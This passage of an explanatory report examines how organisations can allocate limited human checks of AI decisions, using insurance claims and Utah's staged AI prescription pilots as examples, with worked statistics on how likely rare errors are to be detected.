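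People then need time to handle what they receive. For work at Tier 2, Bara suggests setting aside 30–60% of the planned effort for checking the AI's output. If a team can't find that time, it should take on less work rather than reduce the checks. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without getting tired or making too many errors. The number differs between fields, so an insurer would have to measure it for its own staff.

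In the example, practice is worth far more than it costs. If people's error rate on the rare cases they receive rises from 10% to 25%, the total cost rises by 600,000, while the extra practice on typical claims suggested earlier would cost only about 11,000 a year. Bara recommends regular periods in which people work without AI, and planted errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch, but expects these measures to be among the first a busy team drops. An insurer could guard against this by making the measures a condition of using AI on those claims.

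### Where to spend a fixed number of human checks

Most organisations can check only a limited number of AI decisions, and they don't know beforehand where the AI is unreliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for this situation. It estimates an average for each of several groups, such as the AI's error rate on each type of claim, and uses the result of each check to decide which group to check next.

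The method combines a few human checks with many AI predictions. Suppose adjusters check 50 of 1,000 back injury claims, and an AI has scored all 1,000 for how likely the decision on each claim is to be wrong. If the average score is higher across all 1,000 than across the 50, the 50 were probably easier than usual, so the method raises the error rate the adjusters found by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is close to one if the scores closely follow the adjusters' findings, and zero if the scores don't predict those findings.

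Some uncertainty remains after this correction. Ye and colleagues call it the group's *rectification difficulty*, *A*. With *n* checks, the expected squared error of the group's estimate is *A*/*n*. If *w* is the importance of the group and *c* the cost of one check, the best way to divide the budget is to make

*n* proportional to √(*wA* / *c*)

With equal importance and cost, a group that is four times as difficult should therefore get twice as many checks.

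The insurer doesn't know *A* at the start, so the method learns it along the way:

1. Check a few cases in every group. Ye and colleagues used three.
2. Estimate each group's difficulty from the checks so far, and add a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks.
3. Multiply the result by the group's importance, then divide by the cost of a check and by the square of the number of checks the group has had.
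4. Check one more case in the group with the highest score, update the estimates, and repeat until the money runs out.

The bonus stops the method from neglecting a group that happened to look easy in its first few checks.

Ye and colleagues proved that this approach does almost as well as it would if every group's difficulty were known from the start. For a large enough budget *B*, the shortfall is at most a constant times ln(*B*)/*B*². Raising the budget from 1,000 checks to 10,000 lowers that limit by a factor of about 75, while the estimation error falls only by a factor of about ten. The proof covers averages of answers that lie within a known range, and it uses a more cautious bonus than the experiments did.

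In a simulation with 100 survey questions and 2,000 human answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% when the answers were divided equally among the questions. The gain was much smaller on real data from a 68-question survey of more than 2,000 people, where a language model had predicted each person's answers. There, the method matched the accuracy of an equal division with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the equal division did better.

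The method did worst on yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the early answers to a question were the same, the method classified the question as easy and mostly stopped asking it, even when its estimate was still wrong. Audits for rare errors have this form, since each check determines whether the AI made a mistake and the answer is nearly always no. If AI errs on 4% of back injury claims, the first three checks have an 88% chance of finding no errors. An insurer should therefore begin with many more than three checks in each group that could contain serious errors. Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus also helps.

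The formula is useful even without the learning. Suppose AI handles 1,000 claims for back injuries and 9,000 for cuts and sprains. It makes errors on 4% of the back injury claims, which cost 5,000 each, and on 1% of the others, which cost 100 each. The insurer wants to estimate its total loss from 500 checks. If it checks 5% of each group, it checks only 50 back injury claims. If it uses the formula, with importance based on the money at stake, it checks about 458, and the typical error in its estimate falls by about two-thirds. This requires rough costs for each group, which the insurer has from the list of rare cases.

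Like the random audits described earlier, these checks measure error rates but catch few individual errors.

### Evidence that widens or narrows the AI's role

Organisations often give AI more freedom after a period without serious errors. Under Bara's rules, AI can move from Tier 3 to Tier 4 after eight work cycles if its error rate stays below a set limit and nobody finds a critical error. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, that takes 16 weeks.

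In the 10,000-case example, about 31 rare cases arrive in 16 weeks, and AI gets about nine of them wrong. If adjusters check 20% of all cases and recognise every error they see, they still have a 15% chance of finding none of the nine. On a desk with 2,000 cases a year, the chance is 68%. Promotion should therefore depend on how many rare cases people have checked, not how many weeks have passed. The earlier calculation showed that people need to check 29 rare cases without finding an error to conclude that the AI's error rate on them is below 10%.

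Bara's rules for reducing the AI's freedom suit rare cases better. A single critical error moves the AI down a tier at once, and any team member can make the change without asking permission. This makes sense because one serious error on a rare case is stronger evidence of how the AI handles such cases than thousands of correct decisions on typical ones.

### Staged release of AI prescriptions in Utah

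Releasing an AI in stages can reveal how well it performs before people review less of its work. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

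The pilot lasts 12 months from its launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes it as relief from certain rules, not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue the company under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

The chance that a problem appears at all during the first two stages depends on how common it is.

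| The problem affects | Chance of at least one case in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The stages are therefore a good test for common faults, such as an AI that regularly recommends too strong a cream, but a poor one for a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. At that rate, the first 500 patients have a 61% chance of including no cases. By the rule of three, 500 patients without harm would still be consistent with a rate as high as one in 167. Physicians would have to follow 2,995 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

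The weekly sample adds to this slowly. Suppose it covers 10% of patients. Among the next 10,000 patients, about ten would suffer the harm, and the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. On average, it would leave out nine of the ten. Physicians would have to sample from about 25,000 more patients to raise the total reviewed from the first 500 to 2,995.

Utah's older pilot for renewals has a better design in one respect. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Reviewing each class separately makes it harder to miss problems with one kind of drug by looking only at the overall average. But a harm that strikes one patient in 1,000 would still have a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 renewals. A mistake with a diabetes or blood pressure drug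 can also be much more serious than one with an acne cream.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the renewal pilot in a letter dated 20 April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that by October the state had added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

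A physician who reviews a prescription that caused harm may still miss the harm, because a bad reaction three weeks later won't appear in the original record. Sending every patient a short message after a month would cover far more people than a weekly sample, and 3,000 honest replies would give a 95% chance of hearing about at least one case.

The acne pilot's most important safeguard against rare harms is probably the limit on what the AI can prescribe. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so an unreviewed error is less likely to do serious damage.
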